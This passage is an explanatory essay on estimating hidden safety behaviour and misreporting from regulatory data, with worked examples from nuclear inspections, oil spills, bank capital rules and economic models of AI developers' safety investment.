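Inspectors' records of safety violations are much more plentiful than accidents. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the NRC found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. The NRC's report to Congress for April to June 1989 listed only one "abnormal occurrence" at an operating nuclear plant, involving poor management controls at the Surry plant.

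But a violation enters the records only if an inspector finds it. A plant that commits ten violations, of which its inspector finds 20%, has the same two recorded violations as a plant that commits four and has an inspector who finds half. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate the two using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. His method, now known as detection-controlled estimation, has one equation for how often a plant commits violations and another for how likely an inspector is to detect them. The analyst estimates both together, looking for the values that best explain the recorded violations:

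expected recorded violations = expected violations × chance of detection

More inspections of the same kind would not separate the two terms. Feinstein modelled violations as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. If an inspector finds each violation with the same probability, the recorded violations also form a Poisson process, whose rate is the violation rate times the probability of detection. The two plants in the example would therefore have the same average number of recorded violations and the same variation from year to year.

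The analyst can learn more if several inspectors visit the same plants. Suppose the average numbers of recorded violations are:

| | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Plant 2 | 4 | 2 |

If each plant behaves the same whoever inspects it, and each inspector finds the same share of violations at both plants, then plant 1 commits twice as many violations as plant 2, and inspector A finds twice as large a share as inspector B. The analyst still doesn't know how many violations each plant commits or what share each inspector finds. Plant 1 may commit eight violations, all of which A finds, or 16, of which A finds half. The analyst can say only that it commits at least eight, since A finds eight.

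To identify the levels, the analyst needs further assumptions. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) discusses the same problem for companies that misstate their accounts. One solution combines a specific formula for the probabilities of misconduct and detection with exclusion restrictions, which require that one characteristic affects only misconduct and another only detection. For nuclear plants, these characteristics might be the reactor's design and the inspector's experience. When the formula and restrictions were both correct in a simulation with 2,000 cases, this approach gave much more accurate estimates than the paper's own method, which relies on outside judgements about detection. Without such assumptions, the data give only a range. If regulators catch 1% of companies each year, and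 the chance of catching an offender is between 10% and 50%, then between 2% and 10% of companies are offenders.

Repeated inspections can also help, because a violation that one inspector misses may still be there for the next to find. Feinstein's model allows for this. Suppose a first inspection finds six violations, the plant corrects them, and a second inspection the next day finds three more. If both inspections catch the same share of the violations present, that share must be half, and the plant began with 12 violations. The estimate would be too low if the remaining violations were harder to find.

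Feinstein used his model to rank plants by their propensity to violate, and to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences. A ranking based on recorded violations alone would make plants with lax inspectors look more compliant than they are. But the exclusion restriction for inspectors fails if plants take more care when they expect a thorough inspector, because the inspector then affects violations as well as detection. It also fails if the NRC sends its best inspectors to its most troublesome plants, unless the model accounts for what makes those plants troublesome.

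### Nuclear plants under new owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether this happened by comparing changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at those that were not.

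Economists call this design difference-in-differences. If unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the plants with new owners and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.2 a year. The comparison removes nationwide trends and any lasting differences between the two groups, but it assumes both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for plant characteristics such as size and technology.

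Hausman's measures included fires, workers' exposure to radiation, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the plants with new owners relative to the others, although she describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. They fell even though the plants with new owners were running more. Other researchers had found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

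Hausman's explanation is that a safety problem can shut a plant down, and shutdowns cost the new owners more. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so at market prices they have earned large operating profits. If a reactor earns $700,000 a day, a 30-day shutdown costs its owner $21 million. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less from a shutdown. In the earlier model of a hypothetical plant, the sale raises R, the private loss from an accident, so the owner chooses a lower risk, just as it would if the fine were higher.

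Higher profits don't always favour safety, because some repairs also require a shutdown. Suppose a repair costs $500,000 and stops the reactor for five days, but removes a 20% chance of a 30-day shutdown, saving one day of running time on average. An owner that earns $700,000 a day will make the repair, while a utility that keeps only $200,000 of each day's earnings will not. If the repair took eight days, it would lose two days on average, and higher profits would make the owner less willing to do it. Hausman's 2011 working paper uses a model of maintenance decisions to show when deregulation should improve safety.

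The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, the effect was much smaller and less significant, and it was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. An improvement that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that owners invested more in safety, though an insignificant result doesn't show that the sales had no effect.

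Even a robust fall in initiating events might exaggerate the fall in serious risk. These events interrupt production, so an owner who profits from running time has a particular reason to prevent them. The owner could do so through better maintenance, or by keeping the reactor running when a more cautious operator would stop. This objection applies less to fires and enforcement actions. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and presumes that it moves with her measures. She also thinks the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

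### Oil spills and the Coast Guard

Oil spills are common enough to study directly. *Optimal Enforcement Strategy to Prevent Oil Spills* (Cohen, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1987, analysed 6,642 spills from tankers and barges in American waters between 1973 and 1977. Many spills happen while crews transfer oil between ship and shore or between vessels. Training, maintenance and better equipment make spills rarer and smaller, but the Coast Guard can't see how much of this work a shipowner has done.

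In Cohen's model, the owner chooses the effort that minimises

effort + expected value of lost oil + expected penalties

Expected penalties depend on how likely the Coast Guard is to detect a spill or a breach of its rules. If heavier enforcement is associated with smaller spills, after adjusting for oil prices and vessel size, the model implies that owners took more care in response. Dennis Epple and Michael Visscher had already found this relationship in 1984. Cohen separated their measure of enforcement into three activities.

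Cohen's estimates imply that doubling the hours the Coast Guard spent watching each oil transfer made spills about 11% smaller, and doubling the hours of port patrols made them about 13% smaller. Inspections to check whether vessels complied with the rules had no significant effect on spill size, although they may have prevented some spills. Cohen could not measure this because he lacked data on how many vessels operated in each area. Spills were about 4% smaller when oil prices were 10% higher. This fits the model, since an owner loses more from a spill when oil is expensive, but for barges alone the effect of price was small and not significant.

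Better detection could produce some of the same results without any extra care. Suppose a port has ten spills of 100 gallons and ten of 10 gallons. The Coast Guard discovers all the large spills but only two of the small ones, so the average recorded spill is 85 gallons. If extra patrols raise the number of small spills discovered from two to eight, the average falls to 60 gallons, although the same amount of oil is spilled. Epple and Visscher found that recorded spills became more frequent as enforcement increased, and attributed this to better detection (recounted in Moffett, Bohara and Gawande, *Governance and Performance*, 2004). If patrols did uncover many small spills, Cohen's estimates overstate how much care the patrols induced.

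Another difficulty is that the Coast Guard may inspect vessels because they have spilled oil before. In a study of thousands of American tank barges, Moffett and colleagues found that inspections appeared to prevent spills when they assumed no link between inspections and past spills, but the result reversed when they allowed for one. They also found that a vessel's violations predicted its spills well, which gives some support for using violations as precursors, at least on barges.

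Viladrich-Grau and Groves (1997), in *The Oil Spill Process*, concluded that enforcement reduced both the number of spills and their size, but that the expected fine had no effect on either. Fines may have been too low to matter. In Cohen's data they averaged $510, although the law set a penalty of $5,000, and about 17% of identified polluters paid no fine.

Cohen calculated how much larger the penalties should be. If owners care only about expected costs and can pay any penalty, a regulator can make them take the right amount of care without ever inspecting it, by charging

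penalty = harm / probability of detection

Cohen estimated that the Coast Guard detected a spill and identified its source about 60% of the time, and that oil left in the water did $3.75 of damage per gallon. The penalty should therefore be at most $6.25 per gallon ($3.75 divided by 0.6). For a 50,000-gallon spill, this is $312,500, compared with the roughly $64,000 a polluter paid in fines and cleanup costs. For a 50-gallon spill, it is $313, compared with about $1,560. Cohen concluded that the Coast Guard was too hard on small spills and perhaps too lenient on large ones. But raising the penalty for a large spill works only if the polluter can pay it.

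### Fines that firms cannot pay

A firm with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, whatever the fine. The economist Steven Shavell called such firms "judgment proof" and showed that they take too little care. The table applies his argument to a firm in the earlier model with A = 1 and no private loss from an accident. For simplicity, it assumes that safety spending does not reduce the assets available to pay a fine.

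| Fine | Risk chosen with assets of $50m | Risk chosen with unlimited assets |
|---|---|---|
| $25m | 4% | 4% |
| $50m | 2% | 2% |
| $100m | 2% | 1% |
| $1,000m | 2% | 0.1% |

The regulator learns from the firm's response when the fine rises from $25 million to $50 million, but not from its response to any further increase. An analyst who forgot the limit would calculate an A of 2 from a 2% risk at a fine of $100 million, and an A of 20 from the same risk at a fine of $1,000 million. She would conclude that safety was up to 20 times as expensive as it is.

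An analyst who knows about the limit can still work out a lower bound on the cost of greater safety. The firm chooses not to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, which would save it $0.5 million a year in expected losses, so the cut must cost at least that much. To find an upper bound, she would need to see the firm make the cut, which no fine can induce it to do. Extrapolating from the firm's responses to smaller fines gives the true cost, about $0.7 million, but only if the formula linking spending to risk still holds at risks the firm has never chosen.

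The law can limit a firm's liability to well below the value of its assets. Before 1970, an American shipowner's liability after an accident could not exceed the remaining value of the vessel. When the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* caused more than $16 million of damage to the British and French coasts, an American court limited the owners' liability to $50, the value of a lifeboat, the only property they had salvaged. They eventually paid about $3 million under an international agreement. In 1970, Congress limited liability for cleanup costs to $100 per ton of the vessel, up to $14 million. Four years later, the tank barge *Dixie Buccaneer* spilled oil into the Mississippi, and its owner stopped cleaning up when the costs reached the limit. The Coast Guard finished the job at a cost of about $1 million.

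In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits nuclear plant owners' liability for accidents. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that in 1987 the act required plants to maintain about $660 million in financial cover. Suppose an owner's liability stops at that amount, and a serious accident would also destroy a reactor worth $2 billion to it. The owner would lose $2.66 billion whether the accident did $10 billion or $100 billion of damage to the public. We might infer from the owner's choices how much it would spend to protect $2.66 billion, but not what it would do if it had to pay for all the harm. The plants in Hausman's study also responded to the value of their own running time, which need not be related to the harm an accident would do to the public.

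Cohen shows that checking how careful a ship's owner was can restore the incentive that a liability limit removes. In his example, a ship will spill either one or two gallons, and its owner can spend $1 on care to reduce the chance of the larger spill from 60% to 40%. Care saves the owner 20 cents' worth of oil on average, so penalties have to provide the other 80 cents of incentive. The regulator detects only 30% of spills, so the penalty for the larger spill must exceed the penalty for the smaller one by at least $13.33. If the owner's liability is limited to $10, penalties based only on the size of the spill can't provide enough incentive. If the regulator also checks the owner's care after detecting a spill, she can charge $6 for the smaller spill and $7 for the larger one, plus $3 if the owner took no care. The total penalty never exceeds $10, and taking care costs the owner less on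 average than not taking it.

Cohen also suggests requiring shipowners to insure against the full penalty. Suppose the firm in the table has to buy insurance against a fine of $1,000 million. If the insurer charges the expected cost, the premium is $20 million a year at a 2% risk and $10 million at a 1% risk, so the firm will spend $0.7 million to halve the risk. Its response to a large fine would be informative again. This works only if the insurer can observe the firm's care and adjust the premium. Cohen (2010), in *Deterring Oil Spills*, notes that insurers have a reason to inspect the firms they cover. An insurer that can't tell a careful firm from a careless one has to charge both the same, and because the insurer pays the fine, the firm would have less reason to take care than without insurance.

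## Banks' risk models: when firms know their answers will be used

Bank regulators have taken a more direct approach by asking firms what they know. Since 2007, large German banks have told their supervisors how likely each corporate borrower is to default, and these estimates help to determine how much of their lending the banks must fund with shareholders' money. Banks know that lower estimates reduce this requirement, so the figures they report may reflect that incentive as well as their beliefs.

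### How capital rules came to rest on banks' own figures

A bank funds its loans with deposits, other borrowing and shareholders' money, called equity or, by regulators, capital. Losses reduce equity first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Equity is therefore a kind of safety investment. Regulators can see it in the accounts, but it is much harder for them to see how much risk it has to cover. Shareholders tend to want less equity than the public does, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift part of any loss to other people.

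In 1988 an international agreement, Basel I, sorted bank assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights and required equity of 8% of the weighted total. An unsecured loan of €100 million to a company needed €8 million of equity, however likely the company was to default. Banks could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without holding more equity. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks calculate the weight from their own estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year. Under the simpler version of its formula, a loan to a company needs equity of 5.19% of the loan if the default probability is 0.38%, and 6.09% if it is 0.54%.

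Regulators had already adopted this approach for trading losses in the 1990s. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected it to bring capital requirements closer to banks' true exposures.

The rule resembles asking a firm to state its hidden type, since the bank knows its borrowers and the regulator does not. But in the bus menu example, an efficient operator had a reason to reveal itself, and an inefficient one would have lost money by imitating it. Basel II's formula has no similar penalty for misreporting. Every bank needs less equity if it reports a lower probability of default, whether or not the figure is accurate, so honest reporting depends on the supervisors who approve and monitor the models.

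### One borrower, two reported risks

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used Germany's phased introduction of Basel II to test how honestly banks estimated the risk of their loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the new model-based approach. These banks had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, and the whole process could take five years. During that time, a bank estimated default probabilities for all its corporate loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only in the portfolios it had already moved.

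The table compares the 45 banks' average estimates with the share of loans that went into default over the following year.

| Year | Estimate where it affects capital | Actual defaults | Estimate where it does not | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
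| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, during both the recession and the recovery. The other estimates were about right in 2008 and too high after that.

The two sets of portfolios contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had loans of both kinds from different banks in the same year. A default on one loan normally puts a company in default on all of them, so the banks were estimating the same probability. For the same company, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not.

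Banks also understated default probabilities most where they had most to gain. Basel II's formula is steepest at low probabilities, so a small reduction there lowers required equity the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times the reported figure. Honest errors could explain part of this pattern, because loans whose risk a bank accidentally underestimated are more likely to fall in the lowest quarter. But if the errors were honest and cancelled out overall, the estimates in the highest quarter would have been too high, not too low. Banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement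 on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

It is less certain whether the banks knew what they were doing. They charged average interest of 8.8% on the loans whose estimates affected capital and 7.9% on the others, which suggests to Behn and colleagues that the banks recognised the higher risk. The gap also appears between loans to the same company, but there both lenders face the same chance of default, so the gap may instead reflect how much each bank expected to recover after a default.

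After moving a portfolio, banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers, a change supervisors might have noticed. But their estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans granted in the year before it. Banks may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower's managers out of the new estimates. Or the gap may reflect a winner's curse. Suppose three banks honestly put a company's default probability at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The first can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business, and the credit register records only its estimate of 0.5%. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right to punish dishonesty, but not to judge whether banks hold enough equity.

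### Understating risk when equity is low

Outsiders can check a bank's figure for trading risk within months. Each day the bank reports its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the figures are accurate, losses should exceed them 0.63 times a quarter on average. A reckless bank that reports honestly will report larger figures, so its losses should exceed them as often as a cautious bank's do. The number of times losses exceed the figures therefore measures how accurately a bank reports its risk, not how much risk it takes.

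Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these counts for 16 large banks in Europe, the United States and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Losses exceeded the banks' figures an average of 0.09 times a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 times a quarter from 2007 to 2009, when the financial crisis made accurate figures most valuable. The average over the full period was 0.54, which makes the figures look accurate despite this difference.

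The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower, a typical amount of variation in the data, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%. In 2008 the average bank in the sample needed about $1.7 billion of capital for its trading, so an understatement of that size would have reduced that requirement by roughly $330 million.

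*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a bank that understates its risk as trading a lower capital requirement now for a possible penalty later. Regulators set the requirement by multiplying the bank's reported risk figure by three. If the bank's losses exceed that figure more than four times in a year, regulators raise the multiplier in steps, up to four, and scrutinize the bank more closely. By the time the penalty arrives, a bank that was short of equity may find it easier to raise.

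Low equity and bad models could also go together, if the banks least prepared for the crisis lost the most money. Begley and colleagues tried to separate deliberate understatement from bad models by using the threshold for closer scrutiny. A bank that has exceeded its figure on three days in three quarters can expect to stay under the threshold for the year if it reports honestly. A bank that has exceeded it on four days will probably cross the threshold anyway, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks with four to eight such days averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The test is suggestive, but the higher group has only 24 observations, and bad models would also put banks in it. The difference persisted when Begley and colleagues compared only banks closer to the threshold, whose models should be more similar in quality.

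### Letting a bank name its own limit

In 1995 the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a different rule, the pre-commitment approach, based on work by its economists Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien. Under this rule, a bank states the most it will lose on trading over the next few months, holds that much capital, and pays a penalty if it loses more. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) argues that checking a bank's model against its losses is a weak test. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value at risk by 10% still has about an even chance that its losses will exceed the understated figure no more than four times in a year. The bank also knows things that no model includes, such as how quickly its managers would cut their losses.

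The penalty can make the named figure truthful. Suppose that holding a dollar of capital for six months costs a bank 2 cents, and that the fine is $2 for each dollar by which losses exceed the commitment. Raising the commitment by a dollar costs 2 cents and saves $2 whenever losses are larger than the commitment. The bank will therefore keep raising it until

chance of exceeding the commitment = cost of a dollar of capital / fine per dollar of excess

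Here the chance is 0.02/2, or 1%. A bank that believes it has a 1% chance of losing more than $50 million will name $50 million, and a riskier bank that believes it has a 1% chance of losing more than $200 million will name $200 million. The regulator can use the same fine for both without knowing anything about their trades.

The regulator needs to know what capital costs the bank. If it costs 4 cents, the bank will name a lower figure and accept a 2% chance that losses exceed it. A bank that is short of equity probably finds capital expensive, so it would understate its risk even if it could pay any fine.

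Limited liability makes this worse. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of losing $100 million on its trades and a 4% chance of losing $50 million. Committing $100 million costs it $2 million. Committing $50 million costs $1 million plus a 2% chance of a $100 million fine, or $3 million on average, so a bank that can pay the fine commits $100 million. But if the bank has only $110 million of equity, a $100 million loss leaves it with $10 million to pay the fine. Committing $50 million then costs only $1.2 million on average, so the bank does that instead, and a larger fine would not change its choice because it could still pay only $10 million.

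The Federal Reserve Board recognised that a bank may ignore penalties it would face only when insolvent, and asked whether it should restrict the approach to well-capitalised banks. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, later modelled how the scheme interacts with deposit insurance that costs a bank the same however much risk it takes. The Board also wanted to be able to suspend penalties during extreme market turmoil. If the bank in the example expects the regulator to waive half of all fines, a $2 fine affects it like a $1 fine, and it will accept a 2% chance of exceeding its commitment. Ten banking organisations tried the approach in a pilot described in *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), but regulators were still using the multiplier in the years Begley and colleagues studied.

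### Hiding low costs from a regulator who learns

In these examples, the bank considers one period at a time. A firm that expects the regulator to learn from its behaviour has a further reason to hide its type. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied this problem in centrally planned economies. A factory that produced a lot one year could expect a higher target the next, so it held back. This is called the ratchet effect.

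The same can happen with safety. Suppose a regulator offers chemical plants one-year contracts that pay them to meet either a basic or a strict safety standard. Plants may decline. A plant's yearly costs depend on what kind of plant it is, which only the plant knows. The costs are as follows.

| | Basic standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost plant | $1m | $2m |
| High-cost plant | $3m | $5m |

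If the programme lasts one year, the regulator can pay $3 million for the basic standard and slightly more than $4 million for the strict one. A low-cost plant gains $2 million from the basic standard and slightly more from the strict one, so it chooses the strict one. A high-cost plant breaks even on the basic standard and would lose almost $1 million on the strict one, so it chooses the basic one, and the regulator can tell each plant's type from its choice.

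Now suppose the programme lasts two years. After the first year, the regulator knows that any plant that chose the strict standard has low costs, so she offers it only $2 million to choose it again. The plant gains about $2 million over the two years. If it had chosen the basic standard in the first year, the regulator would have taken it for a high-cost plant, and it would have gained $2 million each year. A low-cost plant therefore chooses the basic standard in the first year, and an analyst who assumed that first-year choices revealed plants' true costs would wrongly conclude that strict safety was expensive for all of them.

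The regulator can't solve this by paying more in the first year. A low-cost plant would need over $6 million to reveal its low costs, but at that price a high-cost plant would also choose the strict standard, make $1 million and decline the second contract. Raising the payment for the basic standard would stop the high-cost plant from doing this, but would make it more profitable, by the same amount, for a low-cost plant to imitate a high-cost one. Laffont and Tirole (1988) analysed a two-year relationship of this kind, in which the firm also chooses a hidden effort, and found that many different types of firm make the same choice in the first year. For the same reason, an AI developer that writes its own safety framework might promise less than it could deliver if it expects regulators to turn its promises into requirements.

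The menu would again reveal plants' types if the regulator promised to offer the same payments in both years and the plants believed her, because a low-cost plant would then lose nothing by choosing the strict standard in the first year. Laffont and Tirole note that when a firm's type doesn't change, a regulator who can commit does best by repeating the best one-year scheme. But keeping the promise means paying each low-cost plant over $4 million in the second year for work that she now knows costs the plant $2 million. She may find that hard to defend to taxpayers, and her successor may not feel bound by the promise. A weaker promise can be enough. Laffont and Tirole describe a model by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator promises only to keep the firm on and treat it fairly, and firms of different types can still reveal themselves in the first period.

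### Modelling the misreporting

An analyst can still learn from a biased figure by modeling the bias. Begley and colleagues treat the gap between a bank's actual and reported risk as the sum of errors in its model, the effect of its incentives, and chance. If they are right that a bank short of equity understates its risk by 20%, one that reports a value at risk of $80 million has a true value of $100 million. The analyst can't tell this from the report alone, because an honest bank with a true value of $80 million would submit the same figure.

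To separate them, the analyst needs outcomes to compare with the reports. Trading produces an outcome every day, and Behn and colleagues had almost 240,000 yearly observations of loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements. A company that reported its chance of causing a catastrophe would provide no comparable set of outcomes.

Several reports on the same risk can partly make up for missing outcome data if the reporting firms have different incentives. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicates, in which several banks lend to one borrower, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Such comparisons reveal only differences in bias, so they would not show a problem if every bank in a syndicate halved its estimate.

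The analyst also needs something that changes the reward for reporting a low figure without changing the true risk, as the gradual introduction of Basel II did for loans to the same company. To detect a ratchet effect, she needs records from several periods and some knowledge of what firms expected the regulator to do. In the chemical plant example, low-cost plants no longer have a reason to hide their costs in the programme's last year. If the regulator offers the one-year menu again, they will switch to the strict standard, showing that they were imitating high-cost plants before.

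Even a correct model of misreporting may stop working once the regulator uses it. If the regulator multiplies the figures of poorly capitalised banks by 1.25 to undo a 20% understatement, a bank that used to report $80 million can report $64 million and get the same capital requirement as before. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. In 2017 regulators agreed on a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets equity as a share of total assets regardless of their risk. Under a leverage ratio, reporting low risk doesn't reduce the equity a bank needs, but the bank needs as much equity for a safe loan as for a risky one, the weakness that led regulators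 to replace Basel I.

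## Models of AI developers that read the same response differently

AI developers respond to one another as well as to regulators. One company trains a general-purpose model, other companies build products on it, and rival developers watch how fast the first company moves. A rule for one of these companies can therefore change how much another invests in safety. Several recent models of these reactions can lead to opposite conclusions about safety from the same change in a company's behaviour.

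### A weak minimum that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so twice the improvement costs four times as much. In the simplest version,

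company's profit = its share of revenue × final safety − (its own improvement)²

If there is no rule and the companies split revenue equally, each raises safety by 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50. Raising safety further would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and revenue would halve. With the rule, the specialist would have to add the full 0.49 itself or leave the market. It would stay, because it could still make a small profit. The developer therefore stops investing, which loses it only 0.005 in revenue and saves the 0.063 it used to spend, and final safety falls to 0.49.

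The table compares this outcome with the outcome under a stricter rule that applies to both companies.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's improvement | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Specialist's improvement | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Total safety spending | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
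| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Under the weak minimum, total safety spending nearly doubles while safety falls, because it costs more for one company to make the whole improvement than for two to share it. A regulator who tracked spending would think the rule had worked. A difference-in-differences analysis, like Hausman's of nuclear plants, would be even more misleading. The specialist's improvement rises by 0.24 and the unregulated developer's falls by 0.25, so an analyst would credit the rule with a gain of 0.49 when it had reduced safety by 0.01. The rule changes the developer's behaviour too, so the developer isn't a valid comparison.

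If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A lower minimum has no effect, and one slightly above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak minimum will make the product less safe. They also simulated a developer with three specialists, with all the companies able to invest in performance as well as safety. A minimum for the specialists alone reduced the safety of two of the three products and the total safety across all three.

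### When customers make up the difference

Weak minimums do not backfire in Tsoy's model, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies. Each company has a target for how much safety training its product should have. It counts what the provider has already contributed and collects the rest of the data itself:

company's own data = target − provider's contribution

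If the provider's contribution exceeds the target, the company collects nothing. The target depends on things like the cost of accidents and the price of data, but not on what the provider has done.

Suppose the target is 300 data points. The provider's data are less relevant to any one product, so let its contribution to each product be the square root of the number of points it collects. If it collects 10,000, it contributes 100, and each company collects 200. If the provider cuts its collection to 2,500 points, it contributes 50, and each company collects 250. An auditor who examined only the provider would see a 75% cut in safety investment, yet every product would be as safe as before.

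An increase in the provider's safety investment can be just as uninformative. If a regulator makes the provider collect 22,500 points, it contributes 150, and each company cuts its own collection to 150. The provider has more than doubled its safety investment without making any product safer. This exact offsetting stops once the companies collect no data of their own. A provider with many customers may reach that point because its training benefits all of them. A small cut by the provider would then make every product less safe.

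In this model, a minimum for the product companies changes nothing if it is at or below their target. If it is higher, the companies collect more data, and Tsoy proves that the provider never responds by collecting less.

Tsoy says the result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they simplify costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly. The difference in bargaining seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests. Once the minimum determines the final product's safety, the developer's safety work only saves the specialist money, and the developer gets none of that saving. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the access fee after the provider has invested, so a provider whose model needs less extra training can charge more for it.

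Changing the bargain alone can remove the reversal from the example. Suppose the specialist keeps the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee equal to half of what the specialist gains from the deal. They negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. Under these terms, the developer raises safety by 0.25 and the specialist raises it by another 0.50, to a total of 0.75. A minimum below 0.75 gives the developer no reason to do less. A regulator could therefore learn something from the companies' contracts, in particular whether customers pay more for a safer model.

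The two models also differ in how companies react when no minimum constrains them. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer has done, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe by the same amount. But the companies in Tsoy's model replace what the provider stops contributing.

In Tsoy's analysis, businesses that use a provider's AI make up for its missing safeguards because accidents would hurt them. For example, a travel agency's reputation could suffer if its chatbot gave customers unqualified legal advice. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and its reassuring result probably doesn't extend to them. A travel agency has little reason to make up for missing safeguards against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and it may not know how.

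### Why support for a rule reveals little

Both companies in the table earn more under the strict rule than under no rule, so both would support it. Neither would invest as much as the strict rule requires on its own, because each gets only half of the revenue that its work brings in. But the developer also gains from the weak rule that applies only to the specialist. A developer that supports regulation could therefore go on to either double its own contribution to safety or stop contributing.

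Rivals have a similar reason to support common rules. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When a fixed amount of resources is spread across more companies, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises. A company may want a slower race but fear that it will lose if it slows down alone. In an article by his university's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety".

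Suppose two developers each have 100 researchers and a proposed law would require each to assign at least 50 of them to safety. A developer with 20 safety researchers may support the law because it would assign more if its rival did too. A developer that already has 60 may support it because the law would slow its rival without requiring it to change anything. If, for illustration, half of all developers are careful, and 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would support the law, then support raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to only 60%. Opposition would be stronger evidence, raising the probability that a developer is careless from 50% to 80%, though a careful developer might also oppose a law because it was badly drafted. These inferences depend on how much more often careful developers support such laws than careless ones do, and nobody can work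 that out from developers' statements alone, including those of AI companies that have backed or opposed real legislation.

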